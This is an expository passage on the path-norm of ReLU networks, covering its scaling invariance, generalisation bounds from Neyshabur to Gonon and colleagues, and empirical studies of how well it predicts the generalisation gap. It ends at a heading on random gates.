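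In the example, the sums are 2 and 3 in the first layer, 2 and 2 in the second, and 3 at the output, so the product of the largest sums is 3·2·3 = 18. Rescaling h1 by 10 changes the sums to 20 and 3 in the first layer and 1.1 and 1.1 in the second, which raises the product to 20·1.1·3 = 66. The function and the path-norm do not change.

The path-norm never exceeds this product. If we run the network on ones as above, but after each layer raise every value to the largest value in that layer, the output is the product of the layer norms. In the example, (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), the second layer gives (6, 6), and the output is 18. All the weights in this run are non-negative, so raising a value can never lower a later one, and the output is at least as large as the path-norm. In the example, the product exceeds the path-norm by 3 because h1 is raised from 2 to 3 and the paths from h1 to the output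 have a total absolute weight of 1·2 + 1·1 = 3.

If the units in each layer all have the same value in the run, there is nothing to raise and the two measures are equal. Rescaling can always arrange this. Gonon and colleagues go through the hidden units from input to output, divide each unit's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values, and multiply its outgoing weights by that sum. (A unit whose incoming weights are all zero always returns zero, so they set its outgoing weights to zero.) The example becomes:

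```
h1 = ReLU(1/2·x1 − 1/2·x2)
h2 = ReLU(2/3·x1 + 1/3·x2)
g1 = ReLU(2/5·h1 − 3/5·h2)
g2 = ReLU(2/5·h1 + 3/5·h2)
y  = 10·g1 − 5·g2
```

This network computes the same function, and its layer norms are 1, 1 and 15. The path-norm is therefore the smallest product of layer norms that rescaling can reach.

Without rescaling, the product of the layer norms can be arbitrarily larger than the path-norm. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one with incoming weight M and outgoing weight 0, the other with incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight M. Its output is always zero and so is its path-norm, but the product of its layer norms is M². Gonon and colleagues also extend the comparison to networks with skip connections, which have no clear layers. For each path, they multiply the norms of the incoming weights of the units along it, and the path-norm is at most the largest of these products.

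### Where the path-norm came from

Neyshabur and colleagues arrived at the path-norm while studying regularisers, measures of size that training keeps small to limit overfitting. Per-unit regularisation limits the norm of each unit's incoming weights. They proposed looking at whole paths instead. If only paths of small weight lead out of a unit, the unit has little effect on the output, so a large weight going into it shouldn't count for much.

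They then proved that, for layered networks, the smallest path-norm with which an architecture can compute a function equals the smallest product of layer norms. The proof rescales the weights, as in the example above, so that the incoming weights of every hidden unit have norm 1. The inner brackets of the nested sum then all equal 1, and only the output weights remain. For given weights, the two measures can differ, as with the 15 and 18 in the example. For a fixed network with skip connections, even the smallest values can differ, because its paths have different lengths.

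The same paper also describes a drawback of both regularisers, which is that neither favours networks that reuse their units. In the example, h1 and h2 each feed both g1 and g2. If we give g1 and g2 separate copies of h1 and h2, the number of weights rises from 10 to 14 and the sum of their squares from 16 to 23, but the list of path weights doesn't change, so the path-norm stays at 15. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that any function computed by a layered network can be computed with the smallest possible path-norm by a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They point out that this conflicts with the common intuition that early layers of deep networks compute features that many later units share.

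In the same year, *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) presented the path-norm as a way to remove the effect of scaling from max-norm regularisation, which had worked well in practice. Max-norm regularisation limits the largest per-unit norm in the network, but rescaling can change this norm. The paper therefore took its smallest value over all rescalings and showed that this value, raised to the power of the depth, is the path-norm. In the example, the largest sum of absolute incoming weights is 3, and 3³ = 27. Rescaling can bring the sum at all five units to about 2.47, and 2.47³ ≈ 15, which is the path-norm. The paper also observed that a single forward step computes the nested sum, so the path-norm takes little enough computation to use at every step of training.

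## What does a small path-norm prove about performance on new data?

The L1 path-norm limits how fast a network's output can change, so a network that does well on a training image can't do very badly on an image that is almost the same. This alone gives only a weak guarantee. According to Gonon and colleagues, the generic bounds for functions with a limited Lipschitz constant shrink like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so halving such a bound takes 2^3072 times as many examples. Bounds that use the fact that the output is a sum over paths shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes only four times as many examples.

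### The generalisation gap and random signs

A loss function measures how wrong an output is for a particular example. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on a new example minus the average loss on the n training examples. It is usually positive because training fits the weights to the training examples, including their random quirks. The more functions there are to choose from, the easier it is to fit those quirks.

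Rademacher complexity measures how easy this is. Take n inputs and flip a coin for each one to get a random sign ε[i], either +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the set whose values best agree with the signs:

complexity = average over coin flips of the largest value, over all f in the set, of (1/n)·(sum over i of ε[i]·f(x[i]))

If the set has only one function, the complexity is 0, because the signs are as likely to agree with it as to disagree. If the functions take the values 1 and −1 and the set has one for every possible labelling of the inputs, the complexity is 1.

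The expected gap is at most twice the complexity of the set of losses. To prove this, we draw a second list of n fresh examples. The expected gap is then the expected value of the average loss on the fresh list minus the average loss on the training list. Choosing the function that makes this difference largest for each pair of lists can only increase the expected value. Both lists come from the same source, so swapping the i-th fresh example with the i-th training example flips the sign of the i-th difference without changing the expected value. We can therefore put a random sign in front of each difference and still have the same expected value. Splitting the sum into its fresh and training parts gives two terms, each at most the complexity.

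If the loss changes by at most L when the output changes by 1, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the networks. This follows from the contraction argument used below to remove the ReLU. The remaining step is to bound how well networks with a small path-norm can fit random signs.

### The proof for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of any width, no biases and one output:

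f(x) = sum over k of u[k]·ReLU(w[k]·x)

The network's L1 path-norm is the sum over k of |u[k]| times the sum of the absolute entries of w[k]. Suppose this is at most r, and that no input value exceeds B in absolute value.

As in the previous section, we can rescale the network so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1. The absolute values of the output weights then sum to the path-norm. If the path-norm is at most r, the network is therefore r times a weighted average of single units, each with a plus or minus sign in front. When the path-norm is below r, the average also puts some weight on the zero function.

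**Reduce to one unit.** An average can't exceed its largest member. The best agreement of the whole network with the random signs is therefore at most r times the best agreement of a single unit, in absolute value:

(r/n) · largest value over v of |sum over i of ε[i]·ReLU(v·x[i])|

Here v ranges over all weight vectors of total size at most 1. The number of hidden units has dropped out of the calculation.

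**Removing the absolute value** adds a factor of 2 to the bound. The choice v = 0 gives 0, so the largest value of the sum and the largest value of its negative are both at least 0. The largest absolute value is therefore at most these two added together. They have the same average, because reversing every coin turns one into the other.

**Remove the ReLU.** Fix all the signs except ε[1] and write A(v) for the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of ε[1] gives half the largest value, over all pairs v and v′, of

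A(v) + A(v′) + ReLU(v·x[1]) − ReLU(v′·x[1])

The ReLU never magnifies a difference, so this is at most A(v) + A(v′) + |v·x[1] − v′·x[1]|. Swapping v and v′ doesn't change the expression, so we can choose the order that makes the difference positive and drop the absolute value. This gives the same average with v·x[1] in place of ReLU(v·x[1]). Repeating this for each example removes every ReLU without adding a factor to the bound, a result known as the contraction lemma.

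**Bound what is left.** The sum is now v·(sum over i of ε[i]·x[i]), and v has total size at most 1. The best v puts all its weight on one input, so the largest value is the largest of d random sums S[j], in absolute value, where S[j] adds up ε[i] times input j of example i. That is the largest of 2d numbers, the S[j] and their negatives. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(λ·S[j]) is at most exp(λ²·B²·n/2), because the average of e^t and e^(−t) is at most e^(t²/2). The exponential of the largest number is at most the sum of all 2d exponentials. Since the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, taking logarithms gives

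average of the largest ≤ ln(2d)/λ + λ·B²·n/2

The best choice of λ makes the right-hand side B·√(2n·ln(2d)). Putting the factors back together,

complexity ≤ 2·r·B·√(2·ln(2d)/n)

and the expected gap is at most 2L times this.

With a path-norm of 15, 100 inputs between −1 and 1, a million examples and L = 1, the bound on the gap is about 0.2. The bound is the same for ten hidden units as for ten million, and doubling the number of inputs to 200 raises it by only 6 percent. Gonon and colleagues list the same rate, up to constants, for linear regression with weights of bounded L1 norm, so adding a hidden layer of unlimited width increases the bound by only a constant factor.

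### Why depth first cost a factor of 2^D

We can repeat this argument for deeper networks, taking off one layer at a time. Each hidden layer then brings another absolute value and another factor of 2. Neyshabur and colleagues proved in this way that, for depth D (the number of connections on the longest path),

complexity ≤ 2^D·r·B·√(ln(2d)/n)

The bound holds for any network without loops, including those with skip connections, because the path-norm of any such network is at least the smallest product of layer norms among layered networks of the same depth that compute the same function. The bound includes a factor of 2^depth, which is 262,144 at a depth of 18.

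Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether the exponential factor in the depth is necessary and found that it is not for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z). With these, a unit's negative is also a possible unit, so taking the absolute value adds no factor. For the ReLU, they gave a small example in which a layer raises the complexity. The example represents each function by its values at three inputs and starts with (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and their averages. The next layer can subtract half of (0, 1, 1) from half of (1, 0, 1) to get (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). For the signs (−1, −1, 1), the old functions all have a signed sum of 0, while the new one has −0.5. Over all eight sign patterns, the average of the largest absolute sum rises from 1.5 to 1.625. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that a proof that passes the complexity itself from layer to layer can't avoid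 an exponential factor in the depth.

### Moving the factor inside a logarithm

According to Gonon and colleagues, Golowich and colleagues (2018) also went layer by layer, but they tracked the average of an exponential instead of the complexity itself. This helps because a constant in front of the exponentials ends up inside a logarithm, just as the last step of the one-hidden-layer proof starts with 2d exponentials and ends with ln(2d).

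Let S be the largest value of the sum of ε[i]·f(x[i]) over all layered ReLU networks f with one output, no biases and path-norm at most r.

1. Rescale from input to output so that the incoming weights of every hidden unit have total size 1. The sizes of the output weights then add up to at most r.
2. Peel off the output unit. S is at most r times the largest absolute signed sum of any unit in the last hidden layer.
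3. Peel off that layer. Since exp(|s|) is at most exp(s) + exp(−s), removing the absolute value doubles the average of the exponential. Contraction removes the ReLU for free, and the unit's signed sum is then at most the largest absolute sum in the layer before it.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left. There are D − 1 hidden layers, so

average of exp(λ·S) ≤ 2^(D−1)·2d·exp(λ²·r²·B²·n/2)

Take the logarithm, divide by λ and choose the best λ, as before. The result is

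complexity ≤ r·B·√(2·(D·ln 2 + ln d)/n)

At depth 18, the doubling adds 18·ln 2 ≈ 12.5 under the square root instead of multiplying the bound by 262,144.

Golowich and colleagues limited the norm of each layer, which simplifies the peeling but leaves a product of layer norms in the bound. That product can be far larger than the path-norm, as the previous section showed. Barron and Klusowski (2019) obtained the same dependence on depth with the path-norm in place of the product. Both results cover layered networks with one output and no biases. The table compares the bounds as Gonon and colleagues list them, without constants or the common factor L·B/√n. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the measure of size, for a network of depth 18 with 150,528 inputs.

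| Bound | Networks | Measure of size | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | no loops, no biases, one output | path-norm | 2^D·√(ln d) | 905,000 |
| Golowich and colleagues | layered, no biases, one output | product of layer norms | √(D + ln d) | 5.5 |
| Barron and Klusowski | layered, no biases, one output | path-norm | √(D + ln d) | 5.5 |
| Gonon and colleagues | no loops, biases, pooling, several outputs | path-norm | √(D·ln(P·K) + ln(d·m)) | 7.6 |

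In the last row, m is the number of outputs, and P and K describe the pooling units. The value 7.6 is for 1,000 outputs and max-pooling over nine values.

### The theorem for modern networks

Gonon and colleagues state their bound for networks built from ReLU units, units that only add up their inputs, and pooling units that return the k-th largest of their inputs (k = 1 is ordinary max-pooling). Assume for now that there are no biases. If the loss changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two output vectors, and training always returns a network whose L1 path-norm is at most r, then

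expected gap ≤ (4σ/n)·L·C·r

C = √( D·ln((3 + 2P)·K) + ln( (3 + 2P)/(1 + P)·d·m ) )

P is the number of different values of k among the pooling units, and K is the largest number of inputs to any of them. Without pooling, P = 0 and K = 1. The quantity σ measures the size of the inputs and is the square root of the expected value of the larger of n and the sum of each training example's largest squared input value. When every input lies between −1 and 1, σ is √n. The cross-entropy loss, the usual one for classifiers, has L = √2.

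Consider a network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 units and 10 outputs, trained on 50,000 images with pixel values between −1 and 1. Then D = 4, P = 0 and K = 1, so C is about 3.98, and for cross-entropy the bound on the gap is about 0.10·r. The width of the hidden layers doesn't enter the calculation. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so once r exceeds about 23, the theorem no longer guarantees anything better than guessing. Trained image classifiers have path-norms far above this. The theorem only gives an upper limit, so a large path-norm doesn't imply a large gap.

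The number r has to be fixed before the data arrive, but the path-norm of a trained network is known only after training. The usual solution is to prove a high-probability version of the bound for r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on simultaneously, then use the smallest r that is at least the path-norm. This loosens the bound by a factor of up to 2 and adds a small extra term.

The proof follows the steps above, with changes for each new feature.

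- **Several outputs.** Each output gets its own random sign for every example, which costs a factor of √2. The number of outputs then joins the number of inputs in the count of exponentials.
- **Skip connections.** There are no layers to peel, so the proof removes units by their distance from the output, taking one step back along the connections each time. After D steps only inputs remain.
- **Different kinds of unit.** Before each step, the proof splits the units by type. The adding units contribute 1 to the factor in front of the exponential, the ReLU units 2, and each kind of pooling unit 2. This is where 3 + 2P comes from.
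- **Pooling.** Gonon and colleagues prove a new contraction lemma, which replaces a pooling unit with up to K inputs by a sum over those inputs, each with its own random sign. Every step can therefore multiply the number of random sums by K, so K also ends up inside the logarithm.
- **Biases.** Treating biases as weights on an extra constant input raises d to d + 1. This works for every unit except the pooling units, which must have no bias.

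The factor K makes the bound unnecessarily loose for a network that has 152 layers and pools only once. Gonon and colleagues state a sharper bound for ResNets, without writing out its proof, that counts K once for each pooling layer. For the 152-layer network, this lowers the main part of C from about 24 to about 13.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to accuracy, because an arbitrarily small change in the outputs can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Gonon and colleagues use the margin instead, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. For any γ > 0,

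probability of a wrong answer ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (8σ/n)·C·r/γ

Only the ratio r/γ matters here. Multiplying all the output weights by 10 multiplies both the path-norm and every margin by 10 without changing the classifier's predictions. A useful guarantee therefore requires a path-norm that is small relative to the margins on most training examples.

Neither theorem guarantees that training will find such a network. Neyshabur and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, that no efficient algorithm can learn every function computed by a network with one hidden layer and a small path-norm. Their result applies when the allowed norm grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

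### Why the bounds need the L1 norm

The width drops out of the proof because the sum of u[k]·s[k] is at most the sum of the |u[k]| times the largest |s[k]|, and adding more units of the same kind doesn't raise that maximum. If we instead limit the sum of squares of the u[k], the best bound involves √(sum of s[k]²), which grows with the number of units.

A small L2 path-norm guarantees nothing about performance on new data unless the width is also limited. Suppose we replace the unit ReLU(x), which has an outgoing weight of 1, with 100 copies that each have an outgoing weight of 1/100. The function is the same and the L1 path-norm is still 100·(1/100) = 1, but the L2 path-norm drops from 1 to √(100/10,000) = 0.1. With enough copies we can make it as small as we like, so if the width is unlimited, a small L2 path-norm excludes no function. Neyshabur and colleagues use similar copying to show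 that, for networks with at least three layers of weights, limiting each unit's incoming weights in any Lq norm with q > 1 also guarantees nothing about new data unless the width is limited. Their general bound for such norms contains a power of the width.

Gonon and colleagues nevertheless suggest looking for bounds with larger q, because the L2 path-norms of trained networks are many orders of magnitude smaller than their L1 path-norms. By the copying argument, any such bound would have to include the width or another quantity that grows when units are copied.

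### Counting fewer paths

A sum over all paths counts the same weights many times. In *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) propose measuring only enough paths to determine the rest. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights 1, 2 and 3 and outgoing weights 4 and 5. The three paths to the first output have weights 4, 8 and 12, and those to the second have weights 5, 10 and 15. The paths with weights 4, 8, 12 and 5 determine the other two, since 10 = 5·8/4 and 15 = 5·12/4.

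For a general layered network, the basis-path norm uses a skeleton of weights, the diagonal entries of each weight matrix. The basis paths are those that use at most one weight outside the skeleton. If the hidden layers are equally wide, the number of basis paths equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, which is also the dimension of the surface of possible path-liftings. Any other path weight equals a product of the weights of basis paths that leave the skeleton once, divided by weights of skeleton paths. The weights of skeleton paths should therefore be neither very large nor very small. The basis-path norm is the largest value of |ln|p|| over the skeleton paths and |p| over the other basis paths, where p is the path weight.

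Zheng and colleagues' guarantee can't be tighter than the 2015 bound for the L2 path-norm, because they use the basis-path norm to bound the L2 path-norm and then insert the result into that 2015 bound. Their guarantee also keeps the 2015 bound's power of the width. For a network with three hidden layers of 500 units, 50,000 training examples, and inputs and output weights of length 1, their formula allows a gap of more than 25,000 in the probability of error, which can't exceed 1, even if the basis-path norm is 0, its smallest possible value.

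The basis-path norm also depends on how the hidden units are numbered, because renumbering them puts different weights on the diagonal. Renumbering doesn't change the ordinary path-norm. The basis-path norm is infinite if a skeleton weight is exactly zero, as it may be in a pruned network.

Zheng and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with two hidden layers of 16 to 8,192 units each. The test error was lowest at 512 units and then rose slightly. The part of their bound that depends on the basis-path norm followed the same pattern, while the path-norm kept falling. When they varied the depth with 32 units per layer, the test error was lowest at three hidden layers, but the path-norm was smaller at four to six. When they added up to 5,000 examples with deliberately wrong labels to 10,000 correctly labelled ones, both measures rose with the test error, as did the ordinary weight norm. All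 of these comparisons used one small dataset.

They also used the norm as a penalty during training. For a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, replacing the usual penalty on squared weights with this one reduced the average test error over five runs from 5.71 to 5.62 percent.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly turned to other questions. One line of it measures how far training moves the weights. A wide network's random starting weights already give it a large path-norm before it has learned anything from the data. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) therefore replaces the path-norm with the path-norm of the distance from initialisation, so a unit whose incoming weights have barely moved contributes little. In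 its experiments this quantity can be substantially smaller than the standard path-norm, which is the special case where the starting weights are all zero. The bound also covers activation functions other than the ReLU, for which the rescaling step in the proof above can't be used. It applies only to shallow networks, though, so it doesn't address the explosion of the path-norm with depth.

Other results concern networks trained with the path-norm as an explicit penalty. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose activation is the ReLU raised to a power s. It bounds the error of the network that minimises the squared training error plus λ times its L1 path-norm, provided the target function is smooth enough and the noise in the data is rarely large. This is a stronger result than a bound on the gap between training error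 and error on new data, because that gap can be small when both errors are large. However, it needs assumptions about the target function that nobody can check for a typical image classifier.

*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) extends the analysis of path-norm penalties to networks with many layers and gives upper and lower bounds on the error that match. Its results hold for any activation function with a limited slope, even though the penalty is invariant under rescaling only for functions like the ReLU. But they describe networks that minimise the penalised objective, and most networks are trained without such a penalty. The bound by Gonon and colleagues still applies to those networks, using their path-norm after training.

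## How well does the path-norm predict generalisation in trained networks?

We can test the path-norm on real networks in two ways. One is to put a trained network's path-norm into the theorem and check whether the resulting bound is small enough to be useful. The other is to train many networks and check whether those with smaller path-norms have smaller generalisation gaps. A measure can fail the first test and pass the second, because a bound that is far too large for every network may still rank the networks correctly.

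### The bound on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues ran the first test on ResNets for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For the cross-entropy loss, their theorem multiplies the L1 path-norm by √2 and by a constant for the architecture and training set, which is 0.088 for ResNet-18. The ready-trained ResNet-18 in PyTorch, a widely used software library, has an L1 path-norm of 1.3 × 10^30. Therefore

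expected gap ≤ 0.088 × √2 × 1.3 × 10^30 ≈ 1.6 × 10^29

Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Gonon and colleagues estimate that the bound would be informative if the path-norm were about 10. With the path-norm unchanged, bringing the bound down to 1 would take more than 10^58 times as many photographs.

The version of the theorem for accuracy divides the path-norm by a margin γ, which we can choose. The largest margin on any training image is about 30, and with a larger γ the bound exceeds 1 even without the path-norm term. With γ = 30 that term is about 8 × 10^27, so no choice of γ gives a useful bound.

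The table gives the constant and the path-norms for five ResNets, with "overflow" where the L1 run exceeded 32-bit arithmetic.

| ResNet | Constant | L1 path-norm | L2 path-norm | L4 path-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 | 7.2 × 10^−6 |
| 34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10^−6 |
| 50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 | 6.7 × 10^−4 |
| 101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^−4 |
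| 152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |

The L1 and L4 values are so far apart because the network has an enormous number of paths, almost all with tiny weights. ResNet-18 has more than 10^53 paths, so the average absolute path weight is below 10^−23. Adding up that many tiny weights still gives a huge L1 value, but their fourth powers are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the L4 value.

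The theorem doesn't hold for the smaller norms. If we put the L4 path-norm of ResNet-18 into the formula anyway, we get a generalisation gap of about one millionth, far below the gap that ResNets have on ImageNet.

Gonon and colleagues conclude that the path-norm roughly increases with depth. However, the L2 path-norm falls from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, and its jump of six orders of magnitude at ResNet-50 coincides with a change in the type of block. The three deeper networks also use a newer set of PyTorch weights, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Gonon and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on between 1/2 and 1/32 of the images, with three random seeds for each size, and found no clear trend in the L1 path-norm.

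### Pruned networks have smaller path-norms

Some accurate networks have a path-norm below 10^30. Pruning a weight, or setting it to zero, removes every path that uses it, so Gonon and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18. In each round they removed the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights in each convolutional layer and 10 percent in the final layer. They then reset the surviving weights to their values after the fifth epoch (pass through the training data) of the original run and trained the network for 85 more epochs.

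Over 19 rounds of pruning, the L1 path-norm fell from about 10^30 to about 10^17, or between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude per round. The pruned networks had higher test accuracy than the dense network for the first 11 rounds, by which point about 9 percent of the convolutional weights were left. By round 19, about 1.4 percent were left, and accuracy was still far better than guessing.

The experiment shows that networks with similar accuracy can have path-norms that differ by many orders of magnitude. The results come from a single run, and the bound is still about 10^16 for the sparsest network, which is too large to be informative. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether other ways of training, perhaps with a penalty on the path-norm, could produce an accurate network with an informative bound.

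### Early ranking experiments

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) tested how several norms behave when the better network is known in advance. Each norm was divided by the margin. Without this division, the norm mostly reflects how long training ran, because once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its outputs.

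They first trained a VGG network, an older type of image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones. It fitted both perfectly, but training on random labels doesn't help it classify new images. The L1 and L2 path-norms were higher for the networks trained on random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples.

In a second experiment, the training set had 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network classified the 10,000 images perfectly. As the number of random labels increased, test error rose, and the norms generally rose too.

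The third experiment was less favourable to the path-norm. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of varying width on MNIST. A layer of 32 units was enough to fit the training data, but wider networks did better on new data. The path-norms fell as the width increased to 128 units, in line with this improvement. Beyond that, the L1 path-norm rose although the test error did not. The L2 path-norm tracked the test error better, but its generalisation bound also includes a factor that depends on the width, and with that factor the bound couldn't explain the improvement either.

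### Two large comparisons

These experiments changed one thing at a time on a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on a much larger scale. They varied seven settings with three values each, giving 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 so that differences in training length would not dominate the results. Including repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

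The main score is Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap. A measure that ranks every pair correctly scores 1, one that ranks every pair the wrong way scores −1, and one unrelated to the gap scores about 0. Because a measure can score well on τ by tracking a single setting, a second score, Ψ, computes τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averages over the groups and the seven settings.

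The table compares the path-norm with a bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms and with a measure of sharpness. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Sharpness is higher when a smaller change to the weights is enough to spoil the fit to the training data.

| Setting varied | Path-norm | Spectral bound | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
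| Batch size | 0.252 | −0.262 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | 0.270 | −0.762 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.049 | −0.665 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.934 | −0.908 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | 0.153 | −0.131 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | −0.073 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.178 | −0.240 | 0.269 |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.373 | −0.537 | 0.484 |
| Average over settings (Ψ) | 0.311 | −0.434 | 0.516 |

The path-norm's τ of 0.373 means that it ranks about 69 percent of pairs correctly, compared with only about 23 percent for the spectral bound. In every setting, the path-norm's score is positive and the spectral bound's is negative. This supports measuring whole paths instead of multiplying the norms of separate layers.

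However, much of the path-norm's score comes from depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.362, almost the same as the path-norm's. Its Ψ would be only 0.11, compared with 0.311 for the path-norm, so the path-norm does carry some information about the other settings, but its score for the learning rate is close to zero.

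Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) judged 24 measures by their worst cases instead of their averages, because a theory that holds on average can still fail badly in particular cases. Using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. They trained each configuration with 10 random seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks for each pair of configurations, and recorded how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. They left out pairs of configurations whose gaps differed by less than the random noise.

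By this standard all 24 measures failed. Each had at least one pair of configurations for which it was wrong with every combination of seeds. The path-norm still did well on average and the spectral products did poorly, as Jiang and colleagues had found.

The two comparisons gave different results for depth. When only depth changed on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure was much better on average than a coin flip, while Jiang and colleagues gave the path-norm a score of 0.934. The studies used different networks, and most of those in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study used dropout (switching off random units during training). In that study, the number of parameters, which grows with depth, scored −0.909, so the generalisation gap usually shrank as depth increased. Since the path-norm scored high, it usually shrank with depth too. In the ready-trained ResNets above, however,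 the L2 path-norm increases by almost nine orders of magnitude between 34 and 152 layers. A high score for depth in one family of networks is therefore weak evidence about another.

According to Gonon and colleagues, both comparisons also used the L2 path-norm, while their theorem gives a guarantee for the L1 path-norm. Neither the correlations nor the guarantee automatically carries over to the other norm.

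### Small changes in training can reverse the trend

More recent work casts doubt on the correlations themselves. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with between 100 and 50,000 examples. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, and the test error barely changed. The L2 path-norm, which they divide by √n, behaved very differently each time:

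- With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, it started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew.
- With Adam, another common optimiser, and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down.
- With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude.

The learning rate also changed how the path-norm responded to wrong labels. In networks trained on 10,000 images by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the path-norm rose with the share of wrong labels, as in the 2017 experiment on random labels. With a learning rate of 0.001, it fell as the share increased, so it predicted the best generalisation for the network trained on the most wrong labels.

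Zhang and Louis also compared runs whose test errors differed by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, across three architectures and two datasets. They measured how much each generalisation measure varied between such runs, beyond the variation due to random seeds. Path-norms varied a lot. The parameter count didn't vary, but only because training doesn't change it, so stability alone doesn't make a measure good.

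One possible explanation comes from linear regression, where the optimiser can determine which of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly is found. As the training set grows, the same norm can keep changing or level off, depending on the solution. The path-norm would then partly reflect which solutions the optimiser tends to find, rather than how hard the data are to learn.

In Zhang and Louis's experiments, changing the optimiser barely changes the test error. They agree that a good measure of generalisation should depend on the optimiser when the test error does.

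They compute the L2 path-norm by running the network with squared weights on an input of all ones, and they don't mention the correction for max-pooling. ResNet-50 has one max-pooling layer, which takes the maximum over nine values, so leaving out the correction could lower the L2 path-norm by a factor of at most 3, far too little to explain the results.

The other detail is batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. If we multiply the weights before it by 10, the normalisation divides by a number ten times as large, and the function stays the same. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights of one grow exponentially, and they expect its path-norm to explode. This is true under their definition, which uses only the layer weights. Gonon and colleagues include the trained normalisation in the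 network, so in their version the growth in the weights and the larger divisor should cancel. The scale of the weights may therefore cause some of the swings that Zhang and Louis report, and repeating their experiments with the normalisation included would show how much.

### Why the bound is so loose

Gonon and colleagues list several reasons for the gap between the theorem and practice. The most basic are that the L1 path-norm counts inactive paths and ignores cancellation. The example network has a path-norm of 15. If inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, the absolute weights of its active paths add up to about 4.3 on average, and the average size of the slope, after cancellation, is about 2.5. Both effects can be far larger in a network with 10^53 paths.

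Max-pooling adds inactive paths. In ResNet-18, which has a single max-pooling layer over nine values, this accounts for at most one of the roughly 29 excess orders of magnitude.

Weight sharing may matter more. The theorem doesn't use the fact that weights repeat in convolutional layers. Networks with separate weights for each position in the image can fit many more functions, so a proof that used the sharing could give a smaller bound. Gonon and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement but don't estimate its size.

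Their main proposal is to replace the worst case with an average. Ideally, the bound would depend on the slope in each linear region, weighted by the probability that an input falls there. A steep region that inputs almost never reach would then contribute little. They don't derive such a bound. One difficulty is that the regions depend on the network's weights, which are trained on the same examples we would use to estimate how often inputs fall in each region. A region that is rare among the training images might be more common among new ones, so the proof would have to bound this difference for all the networks that training could return.

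A bound of this kind would at least depend on the data, which may be necessary. Zhang and Louis cite work by Gastpar and colleagues (2023) showing that, for networks with many more parameters than examples, no bound can be tight in every situation. Zhang and Louis favour measures of the function over measures of the weights. Their example is a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as the training set grew. But it doesn't use the trained weights, so it can't distinguish a good training run from a bad one on the same data.

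## How much of what a trained network has learned lies in which paths are active?

The path-norm depends only on the path weights, not on which paths are active. As training changes the weights, gates flip, and an input can end up with a very different set of active paths from the one it had at the start. To study this, researchers have simplified the path sum either by treating the gates as random or by holding them fixed while the weights train.

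### Random gates and the spin glass

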